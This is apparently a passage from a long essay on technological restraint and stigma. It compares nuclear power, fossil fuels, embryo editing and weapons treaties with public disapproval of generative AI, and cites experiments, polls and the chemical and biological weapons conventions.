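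Several governments have turned back towards nuclear power since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made gas scarce. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and in April 2026 its government signed a letter of intent to buy the country's reactors (Turki, *Belgium seeks nationalization of nuclear power plants*, 2026). The Swiss parliament backed new plants in June, though opponents say they have enough signatures to force a referendum (Swissinfo, *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power*, 2026). On 28 November about 62 per cent of voters in Taiwan chose to scrap the "nuclear-free homeland" policy (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy*, 2026). The party that proposed the vote argued that Taiwan's AI and chip industries needed the electricity.

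The reversals fit the weak form of the premise, because people became less willing to do without reactors as the alternatives became more expensive. But they are less clear-cut than they look. Germany closed its last three reactors more than a year after the invasion. Its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, calls the exit a "serious strategic mistake" (Nuclear Engineering International's *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout*) but says that this has no consequence for Germany. *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy and reopen door to nuclear* (Wu, 2026) quotes a political scientist who hardly heard anyone discuss the question during the campaign, and the result does not oblige the government to restart any reactors. Worldwide, utilities connected three reactors to the grid in 2025 and shut down seven, according to the German safety organisation GRS.

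Politicians have become freer to defend nuclear power. Ursula von der Leyen supported Germany's nuclear closures as a minister under Merkel, but in March 2026, as president of the European Commission, she called Europe's turn away from nuclear energy a "strategic mistake" (Bloomberg, *EU Made ‘Mistake’ in Phasing Out Nuclear, Von Der Leyen Says*, 2026). Little of a stigma remains if the people who once enforced it can publicly reject it without consequences.

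### Fossil fuels and the divestment campaign

Many people condemn coal, oil and gas even though these fuels supply about four fifths of the world's energy. In July 2012 the American writer Bill McKibben called in *Rolling Stone* for a movement driven by moral outrage at the companies that extract them. His group, 350.org, asked institutions to stop buying fossil fuel shares immediately and to sell the ones they had within five years. It modelled the campaign on the 1980s campaign against firms that did business in South Africa. By October 2013, 41 institutions had joined, according to Mongabay's *Divestment campaign could cause considerable damage to fossil fuel industry* (2013). Ten years later campaigners counted about 1,600, with some $40 trillion in assets, though fossil fuel shares had been only a small part of that.

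Ansar and colleagues studied the fossil fuel divestment campaign in its second year and compared it with earlier ones. They expected it to do the companies little direct financial damage, because university endowments and public pension funds held only 2 to 5 per cent of their assets in fossil fuel shares, and other investors would buy whatever they sold. Even in the long campaign against tobacco, only about 80 of more than 1,000 likely funds ever sold much tobacco stock. Ansar and colleagues thought stigma was a far greater threat, because it could scare off suppliers and recruits and make politicians more willing to pass restrictive laws.

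The evidence that divestment campaigns lead to restrictive laws is weaker than Caldecott and his colleagues suggested. Caldecott told Mongabay that every campaign they reviewed had succeeded in lobbying for restrictive legislation, but their list of nine earlier campaigns records such laws or taxes for only four. The medical evidence would probably have led to many of the tobacco laws without help from investors.

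Some of the condemnation went beyond finance and looks like stigma in the full sense. The Royal Shakespeare Company ended its partnership with BP in 2019 after schoolchildren threatened to boycott its plays. In 2022 Birkbeck, a college of the University of London, barred oil, gas and mining companies from recruiting through its careers service. Neither institution can have thought that the money or the job advertisements were dangerous. Other institutions disagreed, and the British Museum accepted £50 million from BP in 2023.

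Most of these critics still travelled by car and heated their homes with gas. Premise 3 as originally worded is therefore false, at least for a substantial part of the public in rich countries. Critics of electricity and computing found it awkward to condemn things they used themselves. The divestment campaign avoided this problem by blaming the companies that extract and sell fuel rather than the customers who burn it, who often have little choice.

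The campaign has done much less to restrain anyone. The world burned record amounts of both coal and oil in 2024. Ansar and colleagues had expected this, comparing a ban on drilling to Prohibition in 1920s America and pointing out that state-owned companies, which campaigners could hardly influence, held far more oil and gas than ExxonMobil or Shell. Firms can also dilute a stigma, as the cigarette maker Philip Morris did by moving into food.

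They expected coal companies to suffer most, and in some countries this happened. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, but it had gas and wind to replace coal, and a carbon tax had made coal expensive, so stigma was at most one cause among several. The pressure on lenders has eased. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to align their lending with climate targets, shut down in October 2025 after the largest American banks had left. People can condemn a technology they depend on, but they mostly give it up only where they have an alternative.

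### Heritable genome editing

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Their father had HIV, and He had used CRISPR to try to disable a gene that most strains of the virus use to enter human cells. The changes were heritable, meaning the girls could pass them on to their children. Most medical gene editing changes only some of a patient's cells, such as blood cells, and those changes are not passed on to children.

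More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a letter calling He Jiankui's experiment crazy. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Rice University investigated his former doctoral adviser, so the discredit spread to associates, much as Goffman described. In March 2019 eighteen scientists, two of them pioneers of CRISPR, called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on creating gene-edited children. A survey of national policies published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, and that none expressly permitted them.

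Few people lost much by giving up embryo editing. Couples who carry a serious inherited disease can nearly always have their embryos tested and choose one without it. Even He's patients had an alternative, since clinics can wash sperm to keep a father's HIV from reaching the child. The larger benefits, such as lowering a whole family's risk of heart disease for generations, are still hypothetical. No hospital or industry relied on embryo editing, so it is a much weaker test of Premise 3 than nuclear power is. It resembles the ban on blinding lasers, which also came before anyone needed the weapon.

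The case bears more on the argument's conclusion that only narrow uses can be off limits. CRISPR itself is respectable, and in late 2023 British and American regulators approved the first treatment based on it, for sickle-cell disease. But the stigma on He's work depends on which cells a scientist edits and whether the change passes to descendants, not on the purpose of the edit. Protecting a child from HIV is admirable, and the stigma would apply equally to a heritable edit against sickle-cell disease.

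The stigma against embryo editing may not last. In 2025 American start-ups raised money to develop it to prevent inherited disease, while several scientific societies for gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. If editing becomes safe and can do something that embryo testing cannot, the weak form of Premise 3 implies that the disapproval will fade.

### How common such restraint is

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects "resisted technological temptations". Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines them as situations in which somebody could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then study the promising ones. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes three cases they have investigated: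 nuclear power, geoengineering (for example, cooling the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere) and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also names eleven plausible cases they have not investigated, including human genetic engineering.

The sums involved are enormous, up to $10 trillion a year by mid-century for geoengineering. But AI Impacts itself gives the main reason for doubt when it notes that it is unclear who could have collected the money. Nearly everyone would benefit from a cooler planet, whether or not they paid the company that cooled it. A drug maker that brought out its vaccine a month earlier might not have sold many more doses. If nobody could capture the gain, then giving up these technologies did not mean resisting a very strong temptation.

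Matthijs Maas, who works on AI governance, lists about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed or abandoned for any reason in *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, first published as *Paths Untaken* (2022). They include nuclear-powered aircraft, weather control in war, and most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Maas says many of the cases need much more study. He suspects that the true number is higher, because machines that nobody built leave few records and later observers assume that they would never have worked.

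Many of the candidate cases can be explained without disapproval. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to the petrol engine's more masculine image, but the batteries of the time also held little charge. He finds that restraint reflected real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases.

Neither list can show how often people resist useful technologies, because both researchers looked for cases of restraint and did not count the inventions that people adopted. The lists do show that nuclear power is unusual, since most of the entries are things that nobody had come to rely on, such as geoengineering or a ten-gigaton bomb. Chlorofluorocarbons are another exception. Refrigerators and spray cans everywhere contained them when governments agreed in 1987 to cut production to protect the ozone layer, and chemical companies soon had replacements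 to sell.

### What people depend on when they depend on AI

AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Maas mentions projects that earn nothing for years, control by a single institution, and public aversion. AI companies can sell each model as they go, and AI Impacts expects them to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture the value of reactors or geoengineering.

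People have also taken up AI very quickly. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT alone. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, 88 per cent of organisations said they regularly used AI in at least one part of their business, though only about a third had begun to extend it across the whole company. Around the same time, the US Census Bureau, which surveys many more small firms, found that only about one in ten firms had recently used AI to produce goods or services. Armies are adopting AI too. The Maven system, which grew out of the American project to label drone footage, had more than 20,000 military users by May 2025, and Reuters reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to make it a permanent programme.

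These figures measure use, and people can use something without depending on it. Someone who drafts letters with ChatGPT can write them unaided, as they did a few years ago. A police force that searches crowds with face recognition can go back to officers with photographs, though it would need more staff and miss some suspects. A card company that uses AI to screen payments for fraud would find AI harder to give up, because staff could not check every payment in time, though older software with hand-written rules could catch some of the fraud. Without AI, biologists who now predict the shape of a protein in minutes would have to return to laboratory work that can take months or years.

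Some military uses of AI would also be easier to replace than others. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links that pilots use to steer attack drones. Software can get around this by locking on to the target and guiding the drone over the last stretch. Alternatively, a pilot can keep control through a long optical fibre, which nobody can jam, although the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag. An army that gave up the software would lose some capability, but it could keep fighting with drones. Replacing AI in satellite image analysis would be harder, because there are far more images than analysts can look at.

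If the weak form of Premise 3 is right, restraint has a fair chance where people have a tolerable substitute for what a technology does, and a poor chance where they don't. This supports the argument's conclusion, but for a different reason than Premise 2. According to Premise 2, AI as a whole can't be stigmatized because it is too vague to condemn. But even if people did condemn it, their dependence on AI is a reason to expect that they would keep using most of it, as people who condemn oil keep using oil.

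A defender of the argument could reply that one general model now translates, writes software and gives medical advice, so anyone who renounced it would lose all of these functions. But the companies that sell such models already train them to refuse certain requests, which removes some functions, if imperfectly, and leaves the rest. France and Italy are a warning, however, that a technology may become harder to give up over time. A substitute that is cheap now may not stay cheap, because firms lay off the staff who did the work before and new recruits never learn it.

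People also depend on the systems they already have, not on future ones. A firm that relies on this year's model would lose very little if nobody built a much more capable one, because it could keep using its current model. Premise 3 therefore does not protect systems that do not yet exist, at least until companies release them and people organise their work around them.

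## Social stigma against generative AI

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images or computer code on request. People in offices, studios and publishing houses already lose standing for using it, though writers who doubt that anyone could stigmatize AI are mostly thinking of armies and treaties. The best evidence of this loss of standing comes from experiments in which people judge someone who used AI against someone who did the same work without it.

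### What people lose by using AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, each of which Dolan (2025) describes in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less inclined to mention the tool to anyone. In the second, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. They rated the AI users lazier, less competent and less independent than either of the other groups, whatever the employee's age, gender or job. Help from a colleague lowered ratings less than help from AI, so the penalty was evidently not only for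 getting help.

In the third experiment, about 1,700 people played managers choosing between job candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who never used it, while managers who used it frequently tended to prefer daily users.

Using AI can damage trust as well as reputation. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trust someone less after that person admits to using AI. This happened even when the person had used AI only for proofreading. The loss of trust was smaller among people who like technology and consider AI accurate, but it did not disappear. Trust fell further when a third party exposed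 the AI use, so hiding it is risky.

Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) had British workers count small pictures in a grid, such as frogs among broccoli. Some of the workers could press a button to see a chatbot's answer, which was always right. A second group of 491 people, representative of the British population, then judged workers who had all earned the full £1 bonus. Each judge had 40p and could spend it to destroy a worker's bonus, at 5p for every 1p spent. Judges gained nothing by doing so, but on average they destroyed 36 per cent of the bonus of workers who had used the chatbot for every task. AI use may not account for the whole 36 per cent, because some players of such games destroy strangers' money for no apparent reason. But judges destroyed more the more a worker had relied on the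 chatbot, which is hard to explain unless they resented its use.

Researchers have since found similar penalties in other settings. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people assessed advertisements for fictional family doctors. They rated the doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) reports that people give less help to colleagues they see as dependent on AI. Most participants in this research judged strangers from a few lines of description, and Reif suspects the penalty is weaker among people who already know each other.

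### Workplaces where everyone uses AI

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers at a large technology company the same piece of code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author 9 per cent less competent, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. But only 41 per cent of the company's engineers had taken up AI, and the penalty was 0.46 of a standard deviation among reviewers who did not use it and 0.02 among those who did.

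Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (*Where AI Use Is Normalized*, 2026) repeated the test at Microsoft, where 97.8 per cent of the participants said they used AI to write code. In autumn 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. Randomly assigned labels described each author as junior or senior, and as having used AI or not. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, and the sample was large enough to rule out a penalty as big as the one Acar and colleagues had found. Calling the author junior lowered both ratings.

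Some of the engineers may have missed the AI label, since it appeared in the short message accompanying a code change and nobody checked whether each reviewer had read it. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, so its staff may be unusually tolerant of AI use. Still, the two studies together fit Goffman's point about expectations, since an engineer who uses AI where everyone does so is as unremarkable as the middle-class boy going to the library.

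If that were the full explanation, the stigma would fade as use spread. Schilke and Reimann, writing for the University of Arizona, leave open whether it will. The experiment with doctors gives a reason to doubt it, because the penalty was stronger among younger people, who tend to use AI more themselves. People who are used to AI in their own work do not seem to be more accepting of its use by doctors.

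### Effort, honesty and the kind of task

In the last of Reif and colleagues' experiments, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as taking notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Candidates who used AI seemed worse suited to the manual task, mainly because evaluators who did not use AI thought them lazy. AI users seemed slightly better suited to the digital task.

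In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, psychologists at the University of Kent found that people judged AI users harshly for handing over tasks that bind people together, and much less harshly for handing over coding or scheduling. Jim Everett, one of the researchers, explained that someone who uses AI for a social task seems to care less about the task and what it represents.

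Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), reached a similar explanation by asking people to write down their concerns and then testing those concerns in an experiment. People who learned that someone had used AI saw that person's way of working as less typical, then as less committed and then as less authentic, and so trusted the person less. Only the first impression should fade as AI becomes ordinary. The other two concern whether someone made an effort and whether the work is really theirs, and people judged one another on both long before computers existed.

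The workers who behaved as if taking AI's advice carried a stigma also judged others for relying on AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an earlier version of that paper, they took the evaluator's role and ranked imaginary workers by accuracy and reliance on AI. Accuracy counted most, but some workers who were ten percentage points less accurate ranked higher because they had relied less on AI.

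Niszczota and Grützner's judges destroyed more of a worker's money when the worker merely reported not using the chatbot than when they could see that the worker had not used it, apparently because they suspected a lie. Workers who admitted to heavy use lost less than those whom the judges could see using it heavily, but this benefit was too small to make admitting AI use better than avoiding it.

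### Opposition to AI as such

The evidence above concerns people who use AI. Condemnation of the technology itself would be stronger evidence against Premise 2, that a general-purpose technology offers no object for stigma. The best evidence that some people do condemn it is *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, co-written by Yoel Inbar, who had earlier studied moral opposition to genetically modified food.

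Researchers asked representative samples of Americans about several applications of AI. Between 6 and 44 per cent opposed a given application outright, and most of these opponents said they would do so whatever its benefits. Respondents' answers were so closely correlated across applications that one general moral attitude explained them better than separate judgments of each application's risks and benefits, though opponents usually gave practical reasons. Participants later returned, some of them 573 days after the first survey, for a task in which using AI would have helped them. Each additional standard deviation of moral opposition in the survey was associated with 42 per cent less use of AI in the task.

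This is evidence against Premise 2, though not conclusive. If a single attitude underlies these objections, someone who objects strongly to AI art probably also objects to AI lawyers, but people can still object more to one than the other, as the range from 6 to 44 per cent shows. The opponents' absolutism also deserves the same suspicion as the absolutism in surveys about modified food. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, describes the people who moralize AI as a vocal minority.

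Most people judge AI by what somebody does with it. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 100 ways of using or treating AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant. Five perceptions predicted 91 per cent of the variation between items: whether the act was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it made anyone less accountable. Part of that figure may come from participants attributing bad qualities to whatever they already disliked. After the researchers' strictest correction for this, the five perceptions still predicted 47 per cent.

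People seem to object to AI on principle in a fairly small range of jobs. In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations, separating doubts about how well AI can do a job from objections that would remain however well it did it. According to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from the Poznań University of Economics and Business, participants accepted automation in about 30 per cent of the occupations with AI as it was, and in 58 per cent when they imagined AI that was better and cheaper than a person. More than nine in ten supported AI as an aid to human workers. Nobody surveyed Europeans about genetically modified food in quite this way, but it seems unlikely that nine in ten would have welcomed it as a supplement to ordinary food.

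### Artists, writers and game makers

The stigma is strongest in creative work, where it has led to rules against AI-generated work. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped taking submissions in February 2023 because it was receiving so many stories written by chatbots, and it still refuses them. That April the German artist Boris Eldagsen turned down a prize at the Sony World Photography Awards, revealing that he had made the winning picture with AI to find out whether competitions were ready for it. Many competitions have since banned AI-generated entries.

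Other rules allow AI but require disclosure. The contract that Hollywood's screenwriters won by striking in 2023 lets them use AI if the studio agrees, and requires the studio to tell them when it gives them AI-generated material. Since 2024, Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, has required developers to tell customers about AI-generated content. It later clarified that the rule covers what players see and hear, not programmers' use of AI assistants.

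Some creators advertise that their work is made by humans. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began letting authors put a "Human Authored" mark on their books, though they may still use AI for minor tasks such as checking spelling. The credits of the television series *Pluribus*, which premiered that November, include the line "This show was made by humans." Such a label would have seemed unnecessary five years earlier. Much like labels on food that isn't genetically modified, these labels make works without them look slightly suspect.

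Breaches can damage a developer's reputation. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. Its developers had used AI images as placeholders, and a few reached players before an update replaced them. The organisers objected partly because the studio had declared the game free of generative AI. But the larger Game Awards, which had named it game of the year that same month, did not withdraw the honour, and the game continued to sell.

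A breach is harder to prove in writing than in game making. *Do you have a guilty AI secret?* (Boles, 2026) recounts two disputes from May 2026. The literary magazine *Granta* had to answer allegations that AI had written a prize-winning story, Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove"; Nazir denies this. A writer whose book was about truth in the age of AI admitted to using AI after *The New York Times* found fabricated or misattributed quotations in it. Readers can check a quotation, but nobody can reliably tell from a story alone whether AI wrote it, and editors have no test as good as the laboratory tests for modified soya.

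Artists also object to how companies build these systems. When Christie's in New York held a sale of AI art in early 2025, more than 6,000 artists protested that companies had trained the models on copyrighted pictures without permission from the people who made them. The sale still raised over $700,000. Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* reports that people object more the more they understand how the systems work. Because the objection is to training, it applies to every picture a system produces, even if the user worked hard and was open about using AI.

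### The mathematicians' declaration

On 11 September 2026, 25 mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal published a declaration about AI in mathematics. Tao (2026) says in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that it grew out of a week's discussion among them. They accept that language models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but object that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, which they consider harmful to mathematics and mathematicians. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* that solving the great problems was only "a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mathematicians valued these problems as signposts because whoever solved one had usually found a new method along the way.

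The medallists condemn neither AI nor mathematicians who use it. The *Leiden Declaration*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, likewise tried to settle how mathematicians should use AI. Its drafters thought AI might already have opened "a significant chapter" in the history of mathematics.

More than 7,000 people signed the medallists' text within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), which also published replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thought the objections would seem less convincing over time. He argued that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, explained on his blog why he had not signed. Open disagreement among a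 field's most respected people falls some way short of a stigma, but the declaration directs its disapproval at companies, which few of the experiments or competition rules do.

### Polls and data centres

American opinion of AI has worsened quickly. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a poll by Bentley University and Gallup in which 39 per cent of adults said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent in 2025. Nine per cent said it does more good than harm, and about half gave neither answer. Dislike alone falls short of stigma. But Derek Leben, who teaches ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Bloomberg that people who dislike AI increasingly scrutinise the attitudes of their friends, relatives and colleagues. Such scrutiny is how dislike begins to have negative consequences for other people.

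Opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, has grown even faster. In a Politico survey from July 2026, 41 per cent of American adults said they would oppose one within three miles of their home, compared with 28 per cent in January. Blocking a data centre affects many uses of AI at once, because the same building may serve a cancer researcher, a student cheating on an essay and a bank. The opposition also has practical effects that the office stigma lacks. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay by March 2025.

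It is unclear how much of this opposition is disapproval of AI. Residents complain about electricity bills, water, noise and lost farmland, which would also be grounds to oppose a data centre that only stored films. A survey question about a data centre three miles from home also counts opponents who would accept one thirty miles away. The gas terminal at Oxnard met similar resistance, but natural gas did not become shameful. The opposition to data centres does show that people can oppose a broad technology without defining it, by opposing a physical thing it needs.

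### Whether shame restrains anyone

Use of generative AI has grown throughout. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, and evidently they either tolerate the risk of embarrassment or avoid it by keeping quiet. Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB puts out a wooden box at conferences and invites people to confess anonymously what they do with AI. Among the answers Boles lists, one person had written a book with AI and not disclosed it, and another had used AI to cheat on an ethics course about AI research. Newman's explanation is that people do not know the rules. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, lists hidden use among the consequences of the penalty that Reif and colleagues measured.

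In *Why shaming people about AI slop isn't enough to stop Big AI* (2026), the software entrepreneur Anil Dash, himself a critic of the AI companies, argues that scolding people for using AI mostly makes them quieter about it. He grants that artists and their fans enforce the stigma quite strictly, but he thinks technology companies have already allowed for shame in their business plans. People who are half-embarrassed to be on Facebook still use it, and its owners earn the same from them as from anyone else. The campaign to delete Uber briefly frightened the company's leaders, until they adapted and most customers forgot why they had been angry.

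Dash is right about users who are merely embarrassed, and the experiments support him. A worker who expects a penalty for using AI has good reason to say nothing and little reason to stop. People with a moral objection behave differently, as the 42 per cent figure suggests, but they are restraining themselves, and there are not many of them. Dash says less about the businesses between producers and consumers. Supermarket managers took genetically modified food off British shelves, so shoppers did not have to shame one another. Publishers, game shops and prize juries hold a similar position in the arts, where the stigma has some force. It has much less where an employer pays for the AI and wants staff to use it, and no comparable middleman stands between OpenAI and a student with a phone.

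### What the disapproval is aimed at

Most of the stigma falls on people, for taking credit for effort they did not make or for hiding how they did the work. The judgment depends on whether the task was meant to show care or skill, and on whether the person was honest about using AI. Stigma against the technology itself would not explain why Microsoft's engineers did not mark down colleagues who used it, or why people mind an AI letter of condolence more than an AI timetable. If the stigma attached to particular uses, it should make little difference whether the user admitted to them. The norm against taking undue credit is older than generative AI, which has made it easier to break. A guest who discovers that the groom paid someone to write his wedding speech may think less of him for much the same reason.

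Nearly everyone thinks a few uses of AI are wrong even when the user is honest about them, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone is in a position to be disgraced for these uses. A minority condemns AI in general, and many artists condemn how companies train it. These objections extend beyond particular uses, so the argument's conclusion that people can only restrain AI one use at a time does not fit the disapproval that already exists. But they are weaker than the stigma against passing off someone else's work as one's own effort. That stigma gives people little influence over AI companies, because a firm that trains a more powerful model is not doing this and can announce the model with pride.

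## Treaties that ban purposes instead of technologies

Stigma against users puts so little pressure on AI companies that anyone who wants to restrain AI has to consider law as well. If the argument's conclusion is right, such law must target narrow uses. The closest precedents are the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Germs and poisons are also used in medicine and industry, so the drafters had to outlaw the weapons without banning the peaceful uses.

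### The general purpose criterion

Vaccine makers grow dangerous germs, and plastics factories use phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War. The biological and chemical weapons conventions could not ban such materials outright, so they ban them for every purpose except listed peaceful ones. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, but the term does not refer to general-purpose technologies.

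Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Doctors inject minute doses of botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest poisons known, to relax muscles and smooth wrinkles, and a clinic's supply is lawful. A government that made the toxin by the kilogram would find it hard to justify that quantity for peaceful purposes, and its stock would break the treaty even if it never used it. Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, a professor of international law, writes in his introduction to the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* weapons that the UN General Assembly approved the text by 110 votes to none. The treaty had 190 members by the end of 2025,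 according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only the kinds and amounts which that purpose calls for. The Convention permits four purposes and forbids all others by default. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, lists the four as peaceful work such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military purposes that do not rely on poisoning anyone; and law enforcement, including riot control.

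The default means that the convention also covers newly invented poisons. In 2018 attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok, a nerve agent that the convention covered even though it was not then on any of the convention's lists of chemicals. According to The Trench, Russia tends to emphasise the lists over the criterion. A government that reads the treaty that way can more easily defend whatever the lists leave out.

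Each rule covers a whole class of substances, including those that nobody has made yet. So these treaties do restrain purposes, as the argument's conclusion would suggest, but they reach much further than a ban on one application.

### Chlorine

Waterworks add a little chlorine to drinking water to kill bacteria. In April 1915, German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine against Allied lines near Ypres, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a history from the European Union Institute for Security Studies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the chlorine in a waterworks is not a chemical weapon, because treating water is a peaceful purpose. If a soldier fills a shell with that chlorine, it becomes a chemical weapon before anyone fires the shell, even though it is chemically unchanged.

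Since the difference lies in intent, investigators have to infer it from the circumstances. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, did this for an attack on the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. Its fact-finding mission linked an industrial chlorine cylinder to the incident and found that mechanical force had ruptured it. The OPCW (2022) concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the cylinder had been used as a weapon.

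The same question has come up in Sudan's civil war. *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* (Kimball, 2026) summarises an investigation by the broadcaster France 24 that found strong evidence that the army dropped barrels of chlorine near the al-Jaili oil refinery on two days in September 2024. An Indian company had exported the chlorine after the Sudanese importer assured it that the gas would serve "only to treat potable water". The assurance was plausible because about 17 million people in Sudan lack safe drinking water. The Sudanese government denies the allegations. If they are true, the army committed a war crime and a serious violation of the convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025).

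Nobody in this dispute has condemned chlorine itself. Water companies store it openly, and Sudan needs more of it. The disgrace would fall on whoever ordered the barrels dropped, and the government's denial suggests that it knows this. It is less clear whether Sudan has lost any standing. Matiashe (2026), in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*, reports that on 24 November 2026 the convention's members approved a new group of African states for the OPCW's Executive Council that did not include Sudan, a current member. But Rwanda, which nobody has accused of using gas, lost its seat at the same time.

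### What inspectors can check

OPCW inspectors check whether governments have declared their chemicals accurately. They can also investigate alleged attacks. A network of approved laboratories tests samples independently (United Nations, 2024). Inspectors can also carry out a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit that one member demands of another, but no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

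Inspectors use three lists, or schedules, to decide where to look. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, such as sarin, which members may make only in small amounts under close supervision. Schedule 2 includes weapon ingredients that have some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and ink. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses on a large scale, such as phosgene.

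Chlorine is on none of the lists. The world produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, which The Trench considers far too much for any inspection system. The negotiators also did not believe that anyone would choose it as a weapon again. The ban on using chlorine as a weapon therefore depends on investigators who arrive after an attack, whereas the ban on sarin also relies on inspections that can catch a government beforehand. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes, under this system.

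The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, no formal way to verify compliance. Inspectors can learn much less from quantities in biology, because bacteria multiply and a small research sample can become a stockpile within weeks. The tanks used to grow bacteria for weapons are also much like those used for vaccines, and a guilty laboratory can sterilise its equipment before an inspector arrives.

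After joining the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union built up an enormous weapons programme, much of it hidden inside a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed tainted meat until President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The biologist Matthew Meselson led the investigation that traced the deaths to the plant. His *Strengthening the BWC and Criminalizing Biological Weapons Under International Law* (1997) describes the binding agreement with verification measures that members were then drafting. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

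Members are still discussing the problem. Their meetings in 2025 ended in deadlock, although SIPRI judged that the norm remained strong. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* lists compliance and verification among seven topics on which a working group must advise a review conference in 2027. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

The ban did not stop the Soviet Union from making the weapons, but Soviet leaders hid the programme and lied about the deaths, much as Iraq would not admit to using gas. It seems that a ban nobody can check may still make a weapon shameful while doing little to prevent anyone from building it.

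### Peaceful nuclear explosions

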